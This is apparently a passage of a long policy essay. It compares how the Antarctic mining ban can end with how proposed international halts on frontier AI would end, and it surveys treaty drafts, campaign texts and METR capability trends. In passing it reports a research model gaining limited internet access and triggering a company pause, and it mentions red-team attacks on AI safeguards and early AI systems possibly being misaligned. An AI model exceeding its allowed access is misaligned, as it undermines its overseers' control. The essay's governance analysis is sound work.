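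The idea has made little progress. Hemmings had been on New Zealand's delegation at Viña del Mar. ASOC submitted a shortened version of the paper to the 2022 annual meeting in Berlin, but its delegates did not introduce it, so the meeting did not discuss it, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024).

### Unfinished rules in the Arctic and on the seabed

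The 2018 Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement also stops an industry before it starts. Nine states and the European Union signed it to cover waters that melting ice may open to fishing fleets, and it entered into force in June 2021. Article 3 allows members to let their ships fish there commercially only under rules from a regional fisheries organisation or interim rules that the members adopt themselves. Article 4 commits them to a joint scientific programme to learn what lives there and whether fishing could be sustainable. The Antarctic condition includes no matching duty to gather the knowledge needed to decide on mining.

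Members of the Arctic fishing agreement decide matters of substance by consensus, so one of them can delay the rules and keep fishing boats out. But the agreement lasts for an initial 16 years, until June 2037, and then renews for five years at a time only if no member objects. A member that thinks the others are stalling can therefore make the agreement expire by objecting to its renewal, whereas a single objector in Antarctica can only prolong the ban.

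On the international seabed, delay in writing the mining regulations helps the applicant. The Law of the Sea treaty requires companies to get mining contracts from the International Seabed Authority, which is still writing the detailed regulations. Under the "two-year rule" in a 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply can ask the Authority's Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" a pending application, using the treaty's general provisions and any provisional rules. Governments disagree about whether this obliges the Council to approve an application or only to consider it.

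Nauru invoked the two-year rule in June 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 without finished regulations, and the Council later missed its own target of 2025. The Council has declared that commercial mining should not take place without the regulations, but this did not repeal the rule. As of 2026, a sponsoring state can therefore still ask the Council to consider an application while the regulations remain unfinished.

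In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, which the United States can offer because it never joined the law of the sea convention. The Metals Company, the Canadian firm whose subsidiary Nauru sponsors, applied for an American permit within days. China's foreign ministry warned that the policy could be inconsistent with international law and could affect the International Seabed Authority's negotiations, according to The Strategist's *Undersea mining push could echo in Antarctica*.

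The two-year rule gives governments that oppose seabed mining a reason to help write strict regulations, because without them the Council may have to judge an application on general principles. The rule also gives applicants less reason to compromise, since they may do better if the talks fail. Under Article 25(5)(a), failed talks leave the Antarctic ban in place, so a government that wants to mine there has a strong reason to compromise.

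## How the ban has held since 1998

No government has tried to lift the mining ban, so the rules for lifting it are untested. Nobody has opened a mine or drilled an oil well in Antarctica in the nearly 29 years since the Protocol entered into force in 1998, but nobody was mining there before then either, when the only restraint was voluntary. To judge how much the rules have contributed, it helps to look at what governments have said about the ban, how they have treated activity close to its limits, and what they have done where Antarctic resources already make money.

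### Reaffirmations since 2016

At their annual meeting in Santiago in June 2016, 25 years after the Protocol was signed, the Consultative Parties adopted a resolution supporting the ban. They declared their "firm commitment" to retaining Article 7 "as a matter of highest priority", according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016). The Maritime Executive's *Antarctic Mining Ban Reaffirmed* (2016) reported that the United States initiated the resolution. In 1991, the United States had held up the Protocol until it secured a way out of the ban.

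The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting repeated the commitment in a declaration in Prague in 2019 and in two resolutions in Helsinki in 2023. One resolution dealt only with the ban. The other, the *Helsinki Declaration on Climate Change and the Antarctic* (2023), ends by stressing that mining, "including the extraction of fossil fuels", remains prohibited under a Protocol that has no expiry date.

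None of these texts is legally binding, and a government that hopes to mine in 2060 loses little by supporting one now. They carry some weight because any Consultative Party could have blocked them. In Helsinki, Russia complained that Finland had not issued a visa to its head of delegation, and other governments condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty. Russia still did not block the resolution on mining.

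Some governments were keener than others on the 2023 reaffirmation of the ban. According to Daily Maverick's *Helsinki Explained*, the United States drafted the working paper behind it and 23 other Consultative Parties co-sponsored the paper. That leaves five that did not. Daily Maverick also found the Helsinki Declaration weaker than an earlier draft, which had called on governments to explain publicly why the ban is valuable. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Declaration was mainly about climate change and the meeting adopted a separate resolution on mining.

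Mining has had less attention since then. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *第47回南極条約協議国会議（ATCM47）概要*, a summary of the 2025 meeting in Milan, concentrates on tourism, liability, penguins and plastic pollution. The 2026 Hiroshima communiqué, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, notes the Protocol's 35th anniversary and reaffirms peaceful use and scientific cooperation, but does not mention the ban. The ban continues without being reaffirmed, so this lack of attention does not show that support has weakened.

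National laws are stronger evidence than declarations, because governments have to enforce the Protocol against their own citizens and companies. On 6 November 2026 China adopted a law on Antarctic activities that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anyone seeking a permit for an expedition, tourism or shipping must submit an activity plan and an environmental assessment, and the law sets penalties for violations, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on Antarctic activities and environmental protection* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention mining, but the permit system should make it harder for a Chinese company to survey the seabed without its government knowing.

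### The belief that the ban expires in 2048

The 2016 resolution was partly a correction of news reports that the Protocol, or even the Antarctic Treaty, would expire in 2048. Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban* describes these reports, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016) called the claim a common misinterpretation that had worried many conservationists. The Australian Antarctic Division also rejects some people's assumption that a review will happen automatically in 2048. However, its correction gives 1988 rather than 1998 as the year the Protocol entered into force, and fifty years from 1988 would be 2038.

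The mistake probably goes back to how governments described the Protocol in 1991. The chief American delegate told reporters the ban would last at least fifty years, and "at least" is easily left out of a headline. A US House of Representatives committee, quoted by Daily Maverick, said in 1992 that the United States had accepted an "indefinite" ban but refused a "permanent" one. An indefinite ban has no end date but can be ended, and many readers take that to mean it is temporary. A fixed date also makes a better story than a procedure and gives campaigners a deadline to organise around.

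Even people who know the rules can mistakenly treat 2048 as the year the ban ends. Daily Maverick has corrected this error many times, yet in 2023 it wrote that the ban might have reached "the halfway mark to potential annihilation". No state can use the exit right to leave the Protocol before 2053, so even on the worst assumptions the ban had not quite reached the halfway point in 2023.

The parties have answered the myth with the 2016 and 2023 resolutions and by changing the text on the Secretariat's website. Daily Maverick objects that official statements, including the American working paper, play down the ways the ban could end. The complaint is fair, because many official summaries omit the exit right.

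The myth that the ban ends in 2048 could also cause some harm. A government that believes the myth has a reason to survey promising areas before then, and its neighbours may take the surveys as a sign that it plans to mine.

### Russian surveys and the research exemption

Russia has come closest to the limits of the ban. Daily Maverick reports that Rosgeo, Russia's state-owned geological company, has used Cape Town as a base for oil and gas surveys in the Southern Ocean since the ban took effect in 1998. Rosgeo's survey ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, sails as part of the Russian Antarctic Expedition, the national research programme.

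A seismic survey ship tows air guns that send pulses of sound into the seabed. The sound reflects off the boundaries between layers of rock, and sensors towed behind the ship record the echoes. Geologists use the time each echo takes to return to calculate how deep and how thick the layers are. This shows where thick sediments lie and whether their shape could trap oil, but finding out whether there is any oil requires drilling.

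In 2020, after a season in the Riiser-Larsen Sea off East Antarctica, Rosgeo announced that the sedimentary basins of the Antarctic seas might hold about 70 billion tonnes of hydrocarbons. At 7.3 barrels to the tonne, that is 511 billion barrels. In May 2024 British newspapers used this figure in stories about oil that Russia had supposedly found in the Weddell Sea, part of which lies in the sector that Britain claims.

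The word "found" was wrong, because Rosgeo had only estimated what the rocks of several basins might contain. Its figure also included gas. Kingston's 1992 estimate for the US Geological Survey comes to about 37 billion barrels when the gas is converted to its equivalent in oil, so Rosgeo's figure is nearly 14 times as large. Much of the gap may exist because Kingston counted only recoverable oil and gas, while Rosgeo appears to have estimated everything in the ground.

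The newspaper stories followed a hearing in the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee's inquiry into the Antarctic environment. Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics at Royal Holloway, University of London, warned the committee that Russia's surveys could be a step towards extracting oil and gas. David Rutley, a Foreign Office minister, replied that Russia had repeatedly assured the treaty meetings that the work was scientific. The British government did not accuse Russia of breaking the Protocol. Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, said his country would firmly oppose any commercial exploitation.

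Russia therefore relies on the exemption for scientific research. Daily Maverick calls this a pretext and points out that Russia has openly said the surveys serve its long-term geopolitical and economic interests. Those interests do not settle the legal question, because Article 7 does not require a scientist's employer to be disinterested, and many governments fund polar science because they expect to benefit from it. But the scientific explanation is harder to accept when a state company reports its results in tonnes of hydrocarbons.

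A survey's design and the handling of its data give some clue to its purpose. A geologist studying how Antarctica separated from Africa can work with survey lines tens of kilometres apart, while an oil company choosing where to drill needs a dense grid over a small area. Since 1991 the treaty parties have asked for seismic data to go into a shared library, where other researchers can use them in joint projects within four years of collection and anyone can use them after eight. Russia has contributed survey lines to the library, and foreign geologists have worked with them, which supports Russia's account.

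Neither clue is conclusive. Oil companies also begin with widely spaced survey lines, and a country that shares its data can still use them to plan a mine. Because the Protocol bans prospecting, anyone who wants to prospect has an incentive to call it science and publish some of the results.

Other governments have been reluctant to challenge Russia over the surveys, and none has used the Protocol's dispute procedure against it. When Daily Maverick asked about the surveys in 2023, Finland's polar ambassador was unfamiliar with them, and the American embassy in South Africa restated its support for the ban. South Africa, whose port the ship uses, has consistently denied knowing that it was helping a search for oil and gas. American inspectors visited Russian stations in January 2026, but inspectors can learn little at a station about what a ship recorded at sea.

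There are defensible reasons for this caution. A government that took Russia to arbitration might lose, and the ruling would confirm that such surveys are legal. Other countries also run seismic surveys and might not want a tribunal to examine their motives. But outsiders cannot easily tell caution from indifference, because the annual meetings are closed and the minutes have usually appeared late. The Hiroshima minutes came out in less than a month, possibly a record, after Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea pushed for more openness, according to *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026).

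### Twenty-one years without a liability rule

The slow progress of Annex VI gives a better idea of how long changing the mining ban might take. The annex would make the organiser of an expedition or cruise pay for the response to an environmental emergency, such as a fuel spill. Governments negotiated it for 14 years and adopted it in Stockholm in June 2005. To enter into force, it needs approval from all 28 states that were Consultative Parties at the time.

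By 24 November 2026, 19 of the 28 had approved the annex, according to 日本時事新聞's *南極の事故費用、活動の主宰者に負担義務* (2026). Japan's cabinet decided that day to accept it. Once Japan formally notifies its acceptance, eight countries will still have to approve the annex: Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, India, South Korea and the United States.

The table compares the annex with the Protocol. The dates for the annex come from Ferrada and Caldera (2024), *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the annex on liability*.

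| Time since adoption | Protocol: ratifications out of 26 | Annex VI: approvals out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10 | 2 |
| 5 years | 22 | 4 |
| 10 years | In force | 13 |
| 15 years | In force | 17 |
| 20 years | In force | 19 |

France's approval in November 2021 was the most recent to count toward bringing the annex into force. Czechia approved the annex in 2024, but this did not reduce the number of approvals still needed because Czechia was not a Consultative Party in 2005. Russia approved the annex in 2013 and has a national law in force. The United States has neither approved the annex nor brought such a law into force, although American companies ran more than half of the tourist voyages by members of the industry's association in 2024–25.

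Ferrada and Caldera suggest that governments have been slow because they find the annex inadequate, worry about the cost of responding to emergencies and give Antarctica a low priority. Japan's environment minister gave another reason in May 2026, telling parliament that the government had considered its own legislation in light of whether other countries were approving the annex and when it was likely to take effect. If several governments do the same, each waits for the others. Australia, Germany, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have passed laws to carry out the annex, but those laws are suspended until it enters into force.

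The annex's liability limits have meanwhile gone out of date. The annex caps what an operator must pay according to the size of its ship, using limits from a maritime liability agreement. The parties to that agreement raised their limits by 51 per cent in 2012, according to 日本時事新聞, but the annex still has the old ones. Over roughly the same period, tourist voyages rose from 234 in 2011–12 to 562 in 2024–25, according to Japanese Law Translation's *南極地域の環境の保護に関する法律の一部を改正する法律の概要* (2026).

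At the Milan meeting in 2025, governments agreed to review progress every year and to set a time frame by 2030 for resuming talks on liability. They have adopted much the same decision about every five years since 2005, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

The slow approval of Annex VI can reassure anyone who wants to keep the mining ban. Before Japan accepted the annex, eight of the original 26 had not approved it, though few governments openly oppose it. An amendment to lift the ban needs approval from all 26, and at the same pace it would still not be in force after 21 years. A mining regime would also need liability rules, and Ferrada and Caldera consider Annex VI narrower than the liability article in the 1988 minerals convention.

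Countries gain the right to leave the Protocol if a mining amendment is adopted but does not take effect within three years. The slow approval of Annex VI suggests that an amendment could miss this deadline. Only Sweden and Peru had approved the annex after three years, though a mining amendment might move faster because companies would lobby for it.

### The dispute over marine reserves and krill

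Fishing fleets already make money in the Southern Ocean, which makes agreement harder. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which has 26 member states plus the European Union, regulates fishing there by consensus. In 2009 it committed to a system of marine protected areas. It has created only two, one near the South Orkney Islands and one in the Ross Sea, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026).

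On 30 October 2026 the commission ended two weeks of talks in Hobart, having failed for the tenth year in a row to agree on a new protected area. It also failed to revise the rules for krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*). Argentina and Chile had worked on a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula, with support from Brazil and Uruguay. The reserve and four other proposals would together have protected 26 per cent of the Southern Ocean.

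Heath does not name the governments that objected in 2026. In earlier years China and Russia blocked the proposed reserves. They also blocked a krill conservation measure, which then lapsed, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The measure had divided the permitted catch among several areas so that boats could not take all of it from the same feeding grounds. The minutes of the 2025 treaty meeting record several governments' concern that the measure's lapse had led to "the highest krill catch in the region for decades".

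The krill measure had an end date, so an objection was enough to let it lapse. The Arctic fisheries agreement could lapse the same way. The krill measure's lapse is good evidence that the drafters of the mining ban were right to let it continue by default.

### Whether anyone would want to mine

The krill dispute also supports a sceptical view of the mining ban. Governments may find the ban easy to respect because nobody can yet make money from mining in Antarctica, whereas they disagree about fishing because it is already profitable.

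The available figures support the sceptics. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels of oil a day. On Kingston's estimates, all of Antarctica's recoverable oil would meet that demand for about six months, and the fields large enough to be worth developing would meet it for about two months. The estimates are rough, but they give no reason to expect reserves on the scale of Saudi Arabia's.

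Extraction would also be difficult. Ice averaging about two kilometres thick covers some 98 per cent of the land, and its movement would slowly bend or break a shaft sunk through it. Geologists know of iron ore in the Prince Charles Mountains and coal in the Transantarctic Mountains, but companies can get both far more cheaply elsewhere. Offshore, the continental shelf is unusually deep, sea ice covers much of it for most of the year, and icebergs can scrape the seabed where an oil company would place its equipment.

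If OTA's 1989 forecast was right, there would have been no mining in roughly the first twenty years of the ban even without it. The voluntary restraint that preceded the ban also held for about twenty years, without any legal force. Oil cost more than 100 dollars a barrel for most of 2011 to 2014, but no government proposed reconsidering the ban during that time.

One argument for the rules is that they deter companies, some of which were already asking about prospecting in 1970. Companies need secure rights before they will spend heavily on a search, and no member government can lawfully grant those rights under the ban. The ban therefore partly explains the lack of commercial interest. It also partly explains why the estimates are poor, because nobody has drilled the wells that would improve them.

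Companies may look for oil even in icy seas if they can get a licence. Shell spent about seven billion dollars exploring off Arctic Alaska, where the sea is frozen for much of the year, and gave up in 2015 after a disappointing well. No company has taken a similar risk in Antarctica. But Shell's failure also supports the sceptics, since the project did not pay even though Alaska is much closer to ports and customers.

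Russia's behaviour is some evidence that the rules matter. The country has described its surveys as science for more than 25 years and has not licensed anyone to drill. A government that thought the ban meaningless would not need to call its surveys science.

Antarctica probably has no mines because of the cost, but the rules help explain why there has been so little commercial exploration. This effect of the rules is valuable because it spares governments the lobbying that a discovery would bring. No member of the Protocol has yet had to give up a known deposit that it could afford to exploit, so the record since 1998 cannot show whether the ban would hold if one had to. The krill dispute suggests that governments would find it hard to agree in that case, though disagreement alone would leave the ban in place.

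## What current proposals for an AI halt say about ending it

Current proposals for an AI halt cover how to start and police one in far more detail than how to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that the mechanism for ending such an agreement "has received little attention". The Antarctic negotiators also took up the question late, but they settled who votes, what must be in force before the ban can be lifted, and how a dissatisfied state can leave. Most of the AI proposals leave at least one of these points open.

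### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 71,000 people have signed. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent of respondents in the organisers' polling agreed and 5 per cent favoured the status quo.

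The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions a minimum, like the Antarctic requirement that a mining regime be in place first. Meeting them would allow the prohibition to be lifted but would not lift it automatically. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents, and it has no review date, voting rule or right to leave. These omissions are reasonable in a petition, since every extra clause would have lost signatures, but a treaty would have to cover these points.

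### A council of two

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

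An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on them, without ratification by anyone else. Other parties could send recommendations, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The two governments could therefore end the halt as soon as they agreed to, whereas lifting the mining ban after a review conference takes 26 national ratifications.

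They could also loosen it without an amendment. A technical body can change the computing limit unless the United States or China vetoes the change, and it can authorise particular training runs above the limit if its director-general considers them safe. "Fundamental revisions" require an amendment, but the draft does not specify how large an increase in the limit would count as fundamental.

Either government can block a decision to loosen the halt, but this veto protects less than the Antarctic one. The mining ban stays equally strict if nobody acts, whereas a fixed computing limit weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit five years into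 the halt would produce a system as capable as one that needed 243 times as much computation at the start.

The draft restricts research into better training methods to prevent this. If that fails, the limit has to be lowered, and either government can refuse. The director-general can make an emergency change alone, but it lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A government that wanted more powerful AI might therefore get it by blocking decisions, whereas under the Antarctic rules blocking decisions only prolongs the mining ban.

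Scher and colleagues suggest when the restrictions might end. Their conditions include a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. But they appear in the explanation of the plan, not in the agreement's articles on revision and duration. Those articles give the agreement unlimited duration and require a review conference every three years. All parties may attend the conference, but it has no power to change anything.

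A state may withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it has left, other states may still use sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military force if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Unlike withdrawal from the Antarctic Protocol, which frees a state from the mining ban, withdrawal from this agreement would leave a state less able to build AI than before it gave notice.

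These terms would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, the two governments in charge. The Council must approve where a departing state's chips go, and the draft does not suspend a Council member that has given notice of withdrawal. If the United States were leaving, it could therefore veto every proposed destination for its own chips. It would then have to disable them, but China could enforce this only through the measures it could use against any other state.

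Commenters on *New report*, the draft's announcement on the internet forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether the draft had an exit plan. One defender said that the governing body could judge evidence of safety as developers produced it, and that better-informed people should make that decision later. A critic answered that the draft would slow the safety research that any exit depends on. The critic, who had taken part in several wargames of such regimes, also reported that the regimes often broke down.

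Nobody can write a reliable technical test for ending a halt today. But negotiators can decide who votes on ending it, and what happens if the voters disagree, without knowing how to make superintelligence safe. The Antarctic negotiators settled both points without knowing whether there was anything worth mining.

### Five years, then a decision

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, gives the most detailed account of how a halt would end. Finke recommends a five-year agreement to cap the computation used in training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they might agree to extend the halt by two years or to end it.

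Finke does not explain what happens if the parties cannot agree on an extension either. Since the agreement "should end after 5 years" and an extension requires consent, it would presumably lapse. A government that wanted to resume development could then reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. Under the Antarctic rules, failed talks leave the mining ban in place, which favors governments that want to keep it. Finke suggests that a subset of the parties could approve the conditions, but this would help only if the same subset could also approve the extension.

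Finke also acknowledges that, under a fixed term, developers who expected the halt to lapse could spend the time preparing to restart, and lobbyists could time their campaigns to the end date. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

The case for settling the conditions later is that every condition proposed so far has a flaw. One option is to require a system that testers cannot provoke into producing harmful output, but testers can miss attacks that work. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When an open challenge let anyone try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Another option is to wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause one. A council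 of experts could decide instead, but governments might refuse to sign if outsiders could overrule them.

Under Finke's plan, a state could withdraw on four months' notice, citing extraordinary events. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A member that saw a country outside the agreement starting to build one could therefore leave in time to stay ahead. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. MIRI proposes a longer notice period for nearly the opposite purpose, to give the remaining members time to make sure that the departing state cannot compete.

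### Campaign proposals and a bill in Congress

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty that allows the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, only if their safety can be guaranteed. An international agency would approve each large training run. This resembles the permit system in the 1988 minerals convention. PauseAI's 2024 text does not give the agency a voting rule, set a review date or mention withdrawal. The group accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case the ban should never end. It also wants every member of the United Nations to sign, which, taken literally, would let any one member prevent the treaty from taking effect.

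Supporters of a pause have not settled who should run it. In *Pause World*, Elmore would welcome oversight by a body like the United Nations, but also thinks a treaty between only the United States and China would improve on the present situation. The choice would decide whether nearly two hundred governments or just two had a say in ending the pause.

ControlAI, another campaign group, has concentrated on getting a ban adopted. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, by the group's founder (Miotti, 2026), explains how treaty members could monitor data centres and put pressure on non-members, but not how the ban might end. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would ban superintelligence in Britain as a first step towards an international agreement. The group's earlier plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes measures meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The 20 years is a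 target for how long the measures should work, but readers could easily mistake it for an expiry date, as many have done with 2048 in the Antarctic mining ban.

*There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* proposes a numerical test as part of a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A developer could go ahead after showing a regulator that the risk of losing control of its system was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. The number is less precise than it looks. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of data on how its parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system.

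A bill in the US Congress comes closest to the Antarctic condition that rules must be in place before the ban is lifted. The bill, summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. The pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

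The pause would end once the agency's rules were in place, whereas having a mining regime in force in Antarctica only makes it possible to lift the ban. A government in a hurry to end the pause could therefore set up a weak agency quickly. The bill also defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so its ban on superintelligence might still cover many of the systems that the end of the pause would otherwise allow. That ban is meant to be permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it like any other law.

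The table sets out what each text provides.

| Proposal | Date or condition for review | Who decides | Vote | Replacement regime first? | Options for a dissatisfied state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Scientific consensus and public support | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Scher and colleagues | Conference every three years | Executive Council, at first the US and China | Consensus | Suggested in the commentary, not required | Leave on 12 months' notice and give up its chips |
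| Finke | After five years | The parties, on conditions a new body proposes | Agreement of the parties | Agreed conditions, unless the halt lapses | Leave on four months' notice |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | International agency, case by case | Silent | Agency exists from the start | Silent |
| Miotti | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Sanders and Casar | None for the ban; agency and rules for the pause | Silent | Silent | Yes, for the pause | Not applicable to a national law |

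### Antarctica in writing about AI

Nobody appears to have published a detailed case for using the Antarctic Treaty system as a model for AI. Writers on AI treaties mostly borrow from arms control. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also lists mainly weapons-related precedents, and the Antarctic Treaty is not among them.

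Arms control is a natural source for inspection rules, although *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports considerable doubt about copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, because AI develops faster than institutions respond and private companies play a leading part. It is less useful for deciding how to end a prohibition. Finke surveyed agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The survey left out the Antarctic Protocol, which comes fairly close by requiring mining rules to be in force before the ban can be lifted, though that condition does not test whether mining is safe.

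The best-known objection to using the Antarctic model elsewhere concerns the Arctic, where a similar system would have to overcome existing arrangements, as the Wilson Center's *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* points out. In 2008 five Arctic states, including Russia and the United States, declared that they saw no need for a comprehensive new legal regime for the Arctic Ocean. The objection is at least as strong for AI, because governments and companies already have large stakes in the technology.

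### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has agreed to a binding international halt. In the United States, six AI and technology companies have voluntarily committed to forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Six countries and ten companies also signed a Paris declaration on AI safety that month. The declaration sets no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

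Governments can act faster against a single company. Miotti describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also chose to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and no other company or government had promised to stop as well. This made the pause easy to start and end, but critics who thought eleven days was too short had no way to extend it.

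### The case against any halt

Some opponents think a halt would move AI development elsewhere without stopping it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points to American controls on advanced chips. Within a year after Washington tightened them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making Huawei phone chips of a kind the controls were meant to prevent. This example is good evidence about restrictions one country imposes on another, but weaker evidence about an agreement both have signed. Scher and colleagues accept the point for a halt by the United States alone, which they think might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

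Others argue that a halt would hold back safety research, because researchers learn most from studying capable systems and could use those systems as assistants. If the halt can end only when safety research succeeds, and that research needs systems the halt prohibits, the halt could prolong itself. The Antarctic ban doesn't have this problem, since governments can write mining rules without opening a mine. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might be unable to solve the alignment problem, or might be misaligned themselves, so relying on them would be risky. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that safety research would succeed without such systems.

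A halt would also mean giving up benefits such as faster economic growth, and enforcing it would give governments new powers to track chips and monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. But people who would accept such monitoring for a few years may not accept it indefinitely, and the MIRI draft sets no date or agreed test for ending it.

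## Applying the Antarctic procedure to an AI halt

Most proposals for an AI halt leave open how it would end, and the Antarctic rules could fill part of that gap. Their most useful feature is that the mining ban continues by default until governments agree to change it, so failed talks leave it in place. An AI halt could adopt this rule with little change. The fifty-year wait, the veto for every original member and the right to leave would all cause trouble if negotiators copied them unchanged.

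### The clock

The Antarctic governments lost little by waiting fifty years for a review, because nobody was mining and few people expected to start soon. AI changes within months. The evaluation group METR tracks its progress using time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

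At the newer rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Over the three years that Article 25 allows for ratifying a mining amendment, they would grow roughly a thousandfold. An effective halt would slow this growth, but fifty years would still be far too long to wait before reviewing the evidence again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. Even in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world chooses to go slowly, the slowdown delays superintelligence by only about 14 years.

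One advantage of a long wait is that a company that cannot resume work for fifty years has no reason to keep its research staff together, and its lobbyists have no date to work towards. Reviews every two years would give the company a reason to keep its researchers and continue lobbying. But much of the advantage comes from keeping the halt in place by default, not from the length of the wait. If the halt continues whenever a review ends in disagreement, a company would risk a lot of money by paying a thousand researchers to wait for the next review.

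A fixed date also takes no account of what anyone has learned. Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a halt and rates a time limit high for verifiability but low for accuracy. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but the passage of time is poor evidence that AI has become safer. Finke rates progress in safety research and other preparations high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability.

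Negotiators could instead let evidence trigger the review. METR's time horizons are an obvious candidate because diplomats can understand the units, but parties would dispute the measurements. As of January, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

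ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A treaty's legal threshold could tolerate an error of that size because, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, it would change the date on which AI crosses the threshold by only about four months.

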